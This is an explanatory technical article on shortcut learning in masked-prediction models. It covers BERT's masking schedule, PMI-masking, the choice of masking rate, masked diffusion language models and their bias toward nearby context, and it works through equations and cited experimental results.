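# Shortcut learning in masked-prediction models: memorised phrases or learned meaning

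## What is masked prediction, and what counts as a shortcut in it?

Masked prediction trains neural networks on unlabelled data. A program hides part of an input, such as a word in a sentence or a square of a photograph, and the network predicts the hidden part from the rest. The original input supplies the right answer, so almost any large collection of text, images or protein sequences can be used for training. The task resembles the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank test that Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is.

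Masked prediction spread through language processing after 2018, when Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google reported in *BERT* (2018) that a network of that name, trained this way, beat the previous best results on eleven language tasks. Part of the method's appeal comes from the distributional hypothesis, an idea in linguistics that goes back to Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. It holds that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. If that is right, a network that learns to predict which words fit which contexts should also learn a good deal about meaning. But a network can also fill many blanks without learning what the words mean. The word after "Kuala" is almost certainly "Lumpur", for example, and predicting it requires no knowledge of where Malaysia is.

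### Tokens, the loss and BERT's recipe

Language models work on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word breaks into pieces: BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and "flightless" enters the model as "flight" plus "less". For each hidden position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Write $x$ for the sequence, $M$ for the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ for the visible remainder, as *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) does. The masked-word loss is then

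$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.95 it adds 0.05, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the average down over a great many texts. The formula contains the probability of the right token and nothing at all about how the model arrived at it. Most of the trouble with shortcuts starts there.

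Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per predicted token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Masked perplexity is not comparable with that of a left-to-right model, because a masked model has context on both sides of the gap. In a comparison of model sizes by Devlin and colleagues, perplexity on held-out text fell from 5.84 for a small three-layer model to 3.23 for the largest, with 24 layers, while accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. This doesn't establish that a low loss measures understanding, because the larger models were larger in every respect and the comparison doesn't show which of the things they learned improved their accuracy.

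A mask schedule is the rule that decides how much of the input to hide and which parts. In BERT's schedule, the training program picks 15% of the token positions at random, then replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token, swaps 10% for random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every picked position. If the last word of "my dog is hairy" is picked, the model usually sees "my dog is ___", sometimes "my dog is apple" and sometimes the original sentence, but the right answer is always "hairy". A 128-token passage gives about 19 predictions, about 15 of them at mask tokens.

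Training replaces 10% of the selected tokens with random ones and leaves another 10% unchanged because the mask token never appears once the model is in use. Since any visible token might be a random substitute, the model has to keep a usable representation of every token, not just the masked ones. The selection also ignores word boundaries, which matters a lot for shortcuts. It can hide "less" in "flightless" and leave "flight" visible, which makes the blank very easy to fill. Later recipes such as PMI-masking hide whole phrases for this reason.

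In the first stage, pretraining, a model trains on unlabelled text. BERT went through about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia some forty times, learning to predict masked words and whether one passage really followed another. In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning BERT took an hour or less on a single cloud processor for each of the published tasks.

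*BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) tested BERT with no training beyond pretraining. The model filled in blanks over several passes, keeping its most confident predictions first. It restored 61.0% of hidden tokens when 15% were missing, 37.5% at 45% and 24.4% at 60%. The same frozen model correctly answered only 11.0% of the school science questions in the ARC-Easy test, even with the answer options provided. Much of that failure was a matter of form, because 71.4% of its outputs matched none of the options. Fine-tuning largely fixed the form and raised the score to 28.2%, but picking at random among four options gives about 25%. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same type, reached 44.2%. A model can therefore restore well over half the missing words in ordinary text and still have almost no usable grasp of grade-school science.

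### The same idea in images, video and text generation

Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, treat BERT and several later methods as one family. All of them predict missing variables from visible ones under some mask schedule, but they differ in the prediction target and in how much they hide.

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into square patches, hid 75% of them and trained a network to predict the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixel values, over the hidden patches only. They hid so many patches to counter a shortcut. Neighbouring patches look alike, so a network given most of the image can fill a gap by extending lines and textures, while encoding little about what the image shows.

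Another option is to stop asking for pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which uses a latent target: the network predicts a representation of the hidden region, a list of numbers that a second network computes from the full image. With $s_i$ for the target representation of patch $i$ and $\hat{s}_i$ for the prediction, the loss is an average distance,

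$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{s}_i - s_i \rVert .$$

I-JEPA measures the straight-line (L2) distance, while *MJEPA* (2026), a version for sound and video, adds up absolute differences. This design has a possible shortcut of its own. If both networks could change freely, they could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every image to the same list of numbers. As *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) explains, I-JEPA avoids this by making the second network a slowly moving average of the first and by sending no training signal through it.

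Masked diffusion language models bring the idea back to text and use it for writing. Here the schedule covers every masking rate. For each training text, the program draws a rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained their model LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,M}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\right].$$

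The sum is BERT's loss with a new weight, $1/t$. A text of 100 tokens has about 10 hidden at $t = 0.1$, where the weight multiplies each hidden token's loss by 10, and about 90 hidden at $t = 0.9$, where it multiplies each loss by about 1.1. Every masking rate therefore counts equally overall. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) had derived the general form in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*. If $\alpha_t$ is the probability that a token is still visible at time $t$, the weight has size $|\alpha_t'|/(1-\alpha_t)$, and setting $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ gives $1/t$. With this weighting, unlike with BERT's fixed 15% masking rate, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable whole texts are under the model.

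To write, the model starts from a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, it averages 63.9 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a conventional left-to-right model. After instruction tuning, it trails Qwen2.5 7B by 67.1 to 77.1. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, which belongs to the wider family of discrete diffusion models, refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one graphics processor.

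Varying the masking rate makes easy blanks less common but doesn't eliminate them. Under BERT's recipe, the word next to a blank is intact more than 85% of the time. Under the diffusion loss, it is intact half the time, averaged over all masking rates with their weights, so "Kuala" is often still visible when "Lumpur" is masked.

### When a rule is a shortcut

The standard account of shortcuts comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the decision rules a network might adopt by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts pass both of these tests but fail on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule passes all three tests.

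In one toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network scores very well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the experimenters move the shapes around, because it had been using position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons are smaller, and so would recognising the shapes, as a person would. A test on similar data, however large, can't show which of these three rules the network learned.

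Applying this to masked prediction takes some care. Everyone agrees on what the network should be doing with stars and moons, but the loss for a masked word measures only how good the predicted probabilities are. A model that fills "Kuala ___" with "Lumpur" has done nothing wrong, because "Kuala" is excellent evidence for that word. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and in pretraining that is whoever hopes the model will learn meaning. A surface rule is a shortcut relative to that hope, and it does harm when the surface pattern and the meaning favour different words.

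They also give a rule of interpretation, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes when lower ones would do. Under their "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", a model should not be credited with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. Their example is a group of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, but were actually smelling the paint. The canon places the burden of proof on those who claim a model has an ability, and is not itself evidence that the model lacks it. The shortcut explanation also has to be adequate. If it predicts that a model will fail a new test and the model passes, the explanation is in doubt.

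### Four ways to get the same word right

Take the sentence "The police arrested the jewel ___", where the hidden word is "thief".

A model may have seen exactly this sentence in training and reproduce it, which is called verbatim memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a measurable definition that works for any pattern of blanks. A training text counts as extractable if, given the visible tokens, the model restores every hidden token exactly within $n$ tries with probability at least $p$. If one try succeeds with probability $q$, this requires $1-(1-q)^n \ge p$, so a text with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being restored on each try needs 69 tries for an even chance. The paper's example is an email address from LLaDA's training data, which is a much better test item than the jewel thief. Almost nothing in the surrounding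 text helps predict an email address, so exact recovery points to memory. "Thief" is easy to predict from context, so getting it right shows very little about whether the model ever saw the sentence.

The model may instead complete a collocation, a group of words that occur together far more often than their separate frequencies predict. In "jewel thief", for example, the model could predict "thief" from "jewel" without the rest of the sentence. Co-occurrence statistics are looser, because they count which words appear together regardless of order or grammatical relation. "Police", "arrested" and "jewel" all often appear near "thief". A model relying only on these counts would give the same answer if someone shuffled the sentence.

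The remaining way to fill the blank is to represent who did what to whom. The police made the arrest, the blank names the person they arrested, and people arrested over jewels tend to have stolen them.

If each route gives "thief" a probability of 0.9, each adds the same 0.105 to the loss. Changing the sentence is the only way to tell them apart. The table shows what a model would produce using each route alone.

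| Sentence | Verbatim memory | Collocation | Co-occurrence | Who did what to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police arrested the jewel ___. | thief | thief | thief | thief |
| Officers took the jewel ___ into custody. | no answer | thief | thief | thief |
| The police arrested the ___ who had the jewels. | no answer | no answer | thief | thief |
| The jewel ___ thanked the police for the arrest. | no answer | thief | thief | dealer |

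Real models presumably mix all of these, in proportions that vary from blank to blank. Training also puts little pressure on them to move beyond a simple method that works. Once "jewel" alone has brought the probability of "thief" to 0.95, working out who arrested whom might raise it to 0.99, which would lower the loss on that token by 0.04.

### A testable meaning for "learned semantics"

"Learned semantics" has no agreed definition, but out-of-distribution testing suggests a usable one. A model has learned some piece of meaning to the extent that its predictions change when that meaning changes, stay the same when only the wording changes, and do both for word combinations absent from its training data. A change in prediction means a change in probabilities, so in the last row of the table, "dealer" should become more probable relative to "thief", even if neither is the top prediction.

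All three conditions are necessary. A model that reacts to every alteration of a sentence would satisfy the first, and one that always answers "thief" would satisfy the second. The third guards against a model that has memorised many cases. An example is the sentence "The beekeeper arrested the astronaut, so the person in handcuffs was the ___", paired with a version that swaps the beekeeper and the astronaut. Both versions contain the same words, no common phrase determines either answer, and probably few training texts describe either event. A model that answers "astronaut" and then "beekeeper", and keeps answering correctly across many such pairs, is tracking who did what.

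This definition concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model understands anything in a richer sense. It also allows for partial success, since a model could handle arrests well and negation badly.

### Shortcuts that come from labels

Geirhos and colleagues describe a well-known shortcut that BERT used when picking out the correct line of reasoning in a dataset of arguments, a task that has little to do with masked words. BERT did better than chance partly by detecting the word "not", which appeared with the right answer more often than it should have. On a version of the dataset without such cues, its performance fell to chance.

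That cue came from how people built a labelled dataset, and BERT learned it during fine-tuning. The shortcuts in pretraining come from the language itself. The link between "Kuala" and "Lumpur", for example, doesn't come from annotators, so cleaning the labels won't remove it. If a fine-tuned model fails a test of meaning, it may have had the relevant representation after pretraining but not used it because "not" was easier to use. A model that passes may have learned what it needed from the labels. A fair test of what masked prediction teaches therefore looks at the pretrained model before fine-tuning, or compares models that were pretrained differently but fine-tuned the same way.

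## How can a model fill in hidden words without using the rest of the sentence?

The text right next to a blank is often enough to fill it. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, give the example of a sentence about approximating a matrix with the eigenvector for its largest "eigenvalue". BERT's vocabulary has no token for "eigenvalue", so the word enters the model as the four pieces "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". If the training program hides only "igen", the model receives "e-___-val-ue", and almost nothing else in English fits. The model soon learns to fill this blank without using "matrix" or "eigenvector".

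Hiding the whole word would do more to train the model to connect eigenvalues with matrices, but this rarely happens. BERT picks 15% of the tokens at random, so it picks all four pieces of the word together about once in every 2,000 appearances ($0.15^4 \approx 0.0005$). When it picks "igen", at least one of the other three pieces stays visible more than 99% of the time.

A model might still learn meaning from these easier blanks. Levine and colleagues tested this by shrinking BERT's vocabulary, which breaks more words into pieces. For each vocabulary size, they trained one model with BERT's usual random-token masking and another with whole-word masking, which hides every piece of a chosen word. They then fine-tuned all the models on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some questions the passages don't answer. The scores below are F1, which measures the word overlap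 between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Vocabulary size | Tokens per word | Random-token masking | Whole-word masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

Part of the decline comes from the models seeing less text, rather than from shortcuts. They read 512 tokens at a time, and 512 small pieces cover less text than 512 whole words. But the models trained with whole-word masking had the same limit and lost only 2.1 points, while those trained with random-token masking lost 6.5. The difference is probably because random-token masking can hide just part of a word, which the model can guess from the remaining pieces. With the normal vocabulary, the two schemes are only 0.4 points apart because few English words break into pieces.

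### Measuring how strongly words go together

Phrases cause the same problem on a larger scale. English has tens of thousands of words in frequent use but millions of common word combinations, and a model can complete many of these combinations from one visible word, as with "Kuala ___". Giving each phrase its own token would make the vocabulary too large, and many phrases are too rare for a model to learn well as single units. Levine and colleagues kept the vocabulary as it was and used a list of phrases to hide all the words of a phrase at once.

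Raw frequency is a poor guide to what belongs on the list. In BERT's training corpus of Wikipedia and books, "book is" appears 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" only 849 times. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead compares how often two words, $a$ and $b$, occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(ab)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose "Kuala" and "Lumpur" each have a probability of 0.0001 in some corpus. If they were independent, the pair would have a probability of $0.0001 \times 0.0001$, or one in a hundred million. If its actual probability is 0.00009, which is 9,000 times higher, its PMI is $\ln 9000 \approx 9.1$. Now suppose "book" has a probability of 0.001, "is" has 0.01 and "book is" has 0.00002. That pair is only twice as common as it would be by chance, so its PMI is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. In the real corpus, "boolean algebra"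 ranks around 16,000th among word pairs by PMI and "book is" around 760,000th.

For longer phrases, the obvious extension divides the probability of the whole phrase by the product of its words' probabilities. This goes wrong when a phrase contains a strong pair. "Kuala Lumpur is" gets a high score simply because "Kuala" and "Lumpur" go together, although "is" has little to do with either. So Levine and colleagues considered every way $\sigma$ of cutting the phrase into two or more consecutive parts $s$, and took the lowest score:

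$$\mathrm{PMI}_n(w_1 \dots w_n) = \min_{\sigma} \log \frac{p(w_1 \dots w_n)}{\prod_{s \in \sigma} p(s)}.$$

To see the effect, keep the invented numbers above and let "is" follow "Kuala Lumpur" twice as often as chance, which gives the three words a probability of 0.0000018. Let "Lumpur is" have a probability of 0.000002. For "editor in chief", suppose "editor" and "chief" each have a probability of 0.0001, "in" has 0.02, "editor in" has 0.000004, "in chief" has 0.0000025 and the whole phrase has 0.000002. The scores are then:

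| Where the phrase is cut | "Kuala Lumpur is" | "editor in chief" |
|---|---|---|
| Between all three words | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| After the first word | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| After the second word | 0.7 | 8.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.7 | 8.5 |

The simple extension uses only the top row and ranks "Kuala Lumpur is" above "editor in chief". Taking the minimum reverses the order, because "editor in chief" can't be split into unrelated parts. In the real corpus, this change moved "Kuala Lumpur is" from about 43,000th to 1.6 millionth among three-word groups, and "editor in chief" from 210,000th to 33,000th.

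The final list had 800,000 phrases of two to five words, each occurring more than ten times. Levine and colleagues chose that size using 1,000 word groups that people had labelled as collocations or not. About half of all tokens in the corpus fell inside a listed phrase. During training, the program treats each phrase as one unit and hides units at random until it has hidden the usual 15% of tokens. Where one listed phrase contains another, the program uses the longer one, so it hides "the united states air force" as a whole.

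### Better answers from a model that is worse at filling blanks

Levine and colleagues then trained base-size BERT models for a million steps each, changing only the masking scheme. One comparison scheme was random-span masking, from the 2020 SpanBERT model, which hides runs of up to ten words at random positions. These runs often include only part of a phrase, along with unrelated neighbouring words. Besides SQuAD2.0, they tested the models on RACE, a reading test built from English exams for Chinese pupils, and on single-token perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a single missing token in held-out text.

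| Masking scheme | SQuAD2.0 F1 | RACE accuracy | Single-token perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 79.6 | 66.2% | 2.96 |
| Random spans | 80.3 | 66.9% | 4.30 |
| PMI, simple extension | 81.3 | 67.8% | 7.35 |
| PMI, minimum over cuts | 81.4 | 68.4% | 21.85 |

The model with the best reading scores was by far the worst at predicting single tokens. Devlin and colleagues found the opposite relation when they compared model sizes, with lower perplexity accompanying better results. But their models all trained with the same masking scheme, while the models here trained with different ones.

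PMI-masking rarely hides "Lumpur" while leaving "Kuala" visible, so the model gets little practice at the kind of blank that fills a single-token test. Random-token masking gives it much more. The table shows that skill at completing phrases adds little to reading comprehension, not that high perplexity is good for a model. It also shows that perplexity can't be used to rank models trained with different masking methods.

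PMI-masking also reached the final SQuAD2.0 score of random-span masking in about half the steps, but its advantage shrank with longer training. When Levine and colleagues extended the runs to 2.4 million steps on the same 16 gigabytes of text, PMI-masking levelled off and random-span masking caught up on the SQuAD2.0 development questions. After a wider search over fine-tuning settings, PMI-masking still led by 0.8 points on the SQuAD2.0 test questions and 1.4 points on RACE. When they added 38 gigabytes of web text, PMI-masking kept improving and led by 1.6 points on the SQuAD2.0 test questions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be that models learn faster. These scores come from fine-tuned reading tasks, which don't directly measure how much of a sentence the model uses.

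### Hiding more words instead of hiding phrases

All of these comparisons hid 15% of the tokens. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, looked for the masking rate that worked best for each scheme. In models the size of BERT-large, ordinary random masking worked best at about 40%. Raising the rate from 15% to 40% increased the F1 score on an earlier version of SQuAD from 88.0 to 89.8. With every scheme at its best rate, random masking matched or slightly outperformed span masking and PMI-masking.

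One explanation is that a higher masking rate hides more whole phrases by chance. Random masking hides both words of a two-word phrase 2.25% of the time at a 15% rate and 16% of the time at 40%, about seven times as often. Wettig and colleagues counted the fully masked phrases from a PMI list and found an eightfold increase. Random masking at 40% hid about as many as PMI-masking does at 15%.

Another experiment by Wettig and colleagues makes explanations of this kind less convincing. The masking rate sets both how much text is missing and how many predictions the model makes per text. They separated the two by making several copies of each text and hiding a different part in each copy. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 84.5% when 40% of the tokens were missing and the model predicted all of them. It rose to 86.9% when only 5% were missing from each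 of eight copies, so that the model still predicted 40% in total.

If visible neighbours were the main obstacle to learning, the second model should have done worse, since nearly all of its blanks had intact words on both sides. Eight copies also take about eight times as much computing, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a 40% rate works well mainly because the model makes more predictions per pass through a text, and that harder blanks are a side effect with its own drawback. This is compatible with the finding of Levine and colleagues, who held the number of predictions fixed at 15% and found that, under that limit, using them on whole phrases worked better.

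Very high rates have a cost too. At 80%, perplexity rose from 17.7 to over 1,100, yet the fine-tuned model still reached 80.8% on MNLI, against 61.5% for a model with no pretraining. What suffered most clearly was grammar that links distant words, as in "Which book did she say he read?", where "which book" is the object of "read". Hiding most of a text removes the distant evidence along with the nearby evidence. (Image models tolerate such rates better, though there the shape of the hidden region matters as well.)

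Wettig and colleagues compared the masking schemes only on large models, with one training run per setting, while the original PMI experiments used base-size models. The best rate for random masking was only about 20% at base size and 15% for a smaller model. At those rates, random masking hides far fewer complete phrases, so PMI-masking could still have an advantage in small models.

### What later encoders do

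Builders of BERT-style models have mostly followed the simpler advice. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced ModernBERT, an updated design trained on 2 trillion tokens, and set the masking rate at 30%, citing the evidence against 15%. Several models for other languages have adapted its recipe:

| Model | Masking rate | What the program hides |
|---|---|---|
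| ModernBERT (2024) | 30% | tokens |
| Chinese ModernBERT (2025) | 30%, falling to 15% | whole words |
| Latvian ModernBERT (2026) | 30%, then 15% at the end | spans |
| Polish ModernBERT (2026) | falls from stage to stage | tokens at first, then whole words |
| Icelandic ModernBERT (2026) | 30%, then 15% at the end | tokens |

The details come from *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026), *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) and *Beyond IceBERT* (2026). None of the five recipes uses a PMI phrase list. Whole-word and span masking are still used, presumably because they need no corpus statistics. The recipes also tend to lower the masking rate towards the end of training, so the last blanks a model trains on are the easiest. That would be an odd choice if easy blanks did lasting damage, although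 the recipes record what builders chose and don't isolate the effect of masking.

PMI-masking has done better on factual recall. Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023), in *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, continued training T5-small on 10,000 Wikipedia passages and then asked it questions about them without showing the passages. Without this extra training, the model gave the exact answer 51.2% of the time. Random masking raised that to 53.5%, PMI-masking to 55.8%, and masking the names of people, places and other entities to 56.1%. All the schemes hid 15% of the tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether random masking at a higher rate would have done as well.

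A newer approach uses a trained model to select which tokens to hide. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges, 2026) used BERT to find the tokens with the least certain predictions and hid those. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 73.3 to 75.0 for a 109-million-parameter model and from 70.9 to 74.1 for a smaller one. Hiding the tokens with the most certain predictions helped the larger model almost as much, with an average of 74.8, though it should have hurt if the gain came from removing easy blanks. Hiding tokens of middling certainty gave 57.6, with scores near chance on several tasks, which looks like a failed training run. The corpus was small, and BERT's uncertainty was measured while each token was still visible, so it was only a rough guide to how hard the token would be to predict once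 hidden.

The original gain from PMI-masking holds at a fixed masking rate of 15%, but in large models most of it seems to disappear when the rate can be set higher.

### Distance still matters in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models such as LLaDA train at every masking rate, so they often have to predict a word whose neighbours are missing. We might expect this to teach them to use distant text. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA and Dream. Dream is a 7-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model.

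A standard test hides one fact in a long text and asks the model for it. LLaDA always answers correctly within the text length it trained on, so the test is too easy to reveal a preference. Piskorz and colleagues instead made the model infer an unstated rule from examples. In one task, each example lists three words, such as "knit", "quirky" and "persuade", and gives the letter of the adjective. Ten examples follow this rule, while forty distractors use numbers and a different rule, such as choosing the largest. The prompt ends with a new word question whose answer is a single hidden letter. Pairing eight word rules with two number rules gave 16 combinations, each with 1,000 test questions.

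Piskorz and colleagues kept the ten useful examples together and moved them through the prompt as a block. Both models were most accurate when the block came immediately before the question, and accuracy fell steadily as it moved further away. Left-to-right models often show a U-shaped pattern, doing well with information at the very start or the very end of the prompt, but LLaDA and Dream showed no strong advantage when the block was at the start.

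To check whether this meant that the models favour the end of a prompt, Piskorz and colleagues moved the question to other positions. Accuracy was highest when the useful examples were near the question, wherever it stood, so the examples' distance from the mask was what mattered. Dream did better with the examples to the left of the mask, perhaps because it was adapted from a left-to-right model. Both models were least accurate when the question came first.

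Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the model favours nearby text because of the $1/t$ weight in the diffusion loss, which gives each hidden token the most weight when few are hidden and nearby words are usually enough to fill them in. They didn't test this hypothesis by training a model with a different weight. The weight probably isn't the full explanation, because it only makes up for the small number of blanks at low masking rates, and left-to-right models favour nearby text without such a weight.

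Their measurements inside the models point partly the other way. They calculated how much a tiny change to each input token's representation would change the predicted answer's score. Nearby examples had the most influence, but the earliest ones also had considerable influence, so the pattern across positions was U-shaped in all the models. Influence was spread more evenly in the masked diffusion models than in the left-to-right ones, especially before instruction tuning. Distant text therefore does affect the prediction, but it improves the answer less than nearby text does. The measurement shows how sensitive the output is to an example, not whether the model applies the example's rule correctly. It also came from prompts that mixed useful and useless examples at random.

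### Extra masks make things worse

A masked diffusion model writes its answer into a row of masks, and the user often can't know in advance how many it will need. Piskorz and colleagues added extra masks after the answer's mask, had the model fill them all in a single step, and checked only the first position. They had expected the extra masks to push the model to draw more widely on the text.

Accuracy fell instead, by up to 23 percentage points for the base version of LLaDA and 27 for the instruction-tuned version. When a row of dots replaced the extra masks, accuracy fell by at most 3 and 10 points respectively, so repetition alone doesn't explain most of the drop. The drop caused by the masks also grew as the prompt contained more distractors. Dream's accuracy fell less, by 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. The extra masks made LLaDA's accuracy less dependent on the position of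 the useful examples, but mainly because accuracy became poor at every position.

Filling the masks gradually over 40 steps, most confident predictions first, recovered the lost accuracy. That takes longer, and speed is one of the main attractions of these models. Piskorz and colleagues therefore tried a fine-tuning method that makes the number of masks irrelevant. It shows the model two copies of each prompt, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with different numbers of masks at the end. An ordinary prediction loss pushes the model towards the right answer in both copies, and a second term penalises any difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities:

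$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MA}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \lvert p(v) - q(v) \rvert .$$

Here CE is the prediction loss and TV is the total variation distance. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}$ averages this distance over the hidden answer tokens, with a weight for the masking rate, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.8 in one copy and 0.5 in the other, and the missing 0.3 goes to "C", the distance is 0.3.

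Training LLaDA for about 1,200 steps on general instruction data, which contained nothing like the test questions, made it much less sensitive to extra masks. Training with the prediction loss but without the second term did not have this effect. The full method also reduced LLaDA's preference for nearby examples, although it did not target that preference. At least some of the preference therefore comes from training, and later training can undo it.

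### Which blanks does a model learn from?

These models also train slowly because useful information is concentrated in nearby words. Earlier estimates suggest that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computing as a left-to-right model to reach the same loss. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

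One possible difficulty was the number of orders in which the model might have to fill in a text. To isolate this, they trained three models that predict one word at a time. One went from left to right, another used a single scrambled order throughout training, and the third used a new random order for each text. The scrambled-order and random-order models reached about the same loss, and the left-to-right model did much better, so having many orders to learn was evidently not the main difficulty. Both of the worse models often had to predict a word before seeing its neighbours.

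Hong and colleagues then measured how training on individual blanks would change a masked diffusion model. For each blank, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would move. They then hid eight more tokens within some distance of the blank, recomputed the gradient and compared the two directions using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means the direction is unchanged, and a value near 0 means the two directions have almost nothing in common.

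| Distance within which eight more tokens disappear | Similarity of the gradients |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.108 |
| 8 tokens | 0.463 |
| 16 tokens | 0.685 |
| 32 tokens | 0.839 |
| 128 tokens | 0.935 |

Within a distance of four, the eight extra hidden tokens are the four nearest neighbours on each side of the blank, and without them the model learns something almost entirely different from that blank. Hiding eight tokens from anywhere within a distance of 128 hardly changes what it learns. So in a text with very few blanks, most of the visible words contribute little to learning, and the model could have predicted more of them in the same pass. Indeed, the gradient from 32 simultaneous blanks had a similarity of 0.976 to the sum of the gradients from the same blanks one at a time.

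Texts with almost every word hidden are wasteful for a different reason. Their loss is high mostly because the few remaining words don't give enough information to work out the hidden ones. When every word is hidden, a model can do no better than predict each word according to its overall frequency, which gives a loss of 7.02 on the corpus used here. The model had reached that loss by step 10,000 of a million, and had nothing left to learn from such texts.

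So Hong and colleagues drew masking rates from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and dropped the $1/t$ weight. At a masking rate of 10%, both of a blank's immediate neighbours are visible 81% of the time. At 50%, both are visible a quarter of the time, only one half of the time and neither a quarter of the time. With the new schedule, the model reached the standard method's final loss 3.86 times faster on a corpus of news sentences packed together, 2.32 times faster without the packing and 1.78 times faster on web text. Sampling rates evenly and weighting the middle ones more heavily brought no such speed-up, so the gain came from training on more half-hidden texts.

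They also converted GPT-2 Large, a left-to-right model with about 0.7 billion parameters, into a masked diffusion model. On LAMBADA, where the model has to guess the last word of a passage, the bell-shaped schedule raised accuracy from 2.2% to 10.3%. On HellaSwag, where it has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 34.7%. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, stayed at 49.5%, no better than guessing between the two options. In theory, a model with unlimited capacity would end up the same under either schedule, so the gains concern what a real model learns in the training time it has.

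### Short phrases come before whole sentences

Masked-prediction models also appear to learn connections between nearby words before distant ones. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained a masked diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on web text and examined its output at several stages. Until the model had seen about 70 million tokens, the words in its output had no measurable connection to each other. After a billion tokens, short stretches were coherent but whole sentences weren't, as in "because I was in China okay". After ten billion, related words appeared over longer distances, though the sentences still made little overall sense.

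Favero and colleagues explain this with an artificial grammar shaped like a tree. Each symbol expands into a short string of symbols on the level below, with $m$ alternatives to choose from, until the lowest level gives the visible tokens. A learner can discover that two strings are interchangeable because they occur in the same contexts, much as the distributional hypothesis suggests for words. But each additional level makes the evidence fainter. With $v$ symbols per level, the correlation that reveals the structure at level $\ell$ has a typical size of $(v^3 m^{\ell+2})^{-1/2}$. In $P$ training texts, random noise has a size of about $(v^2 m P)^{-1/2}$. The signal stands out once the two are equal, which gives

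$$P \approx v\,m^{\ell+1}.$$

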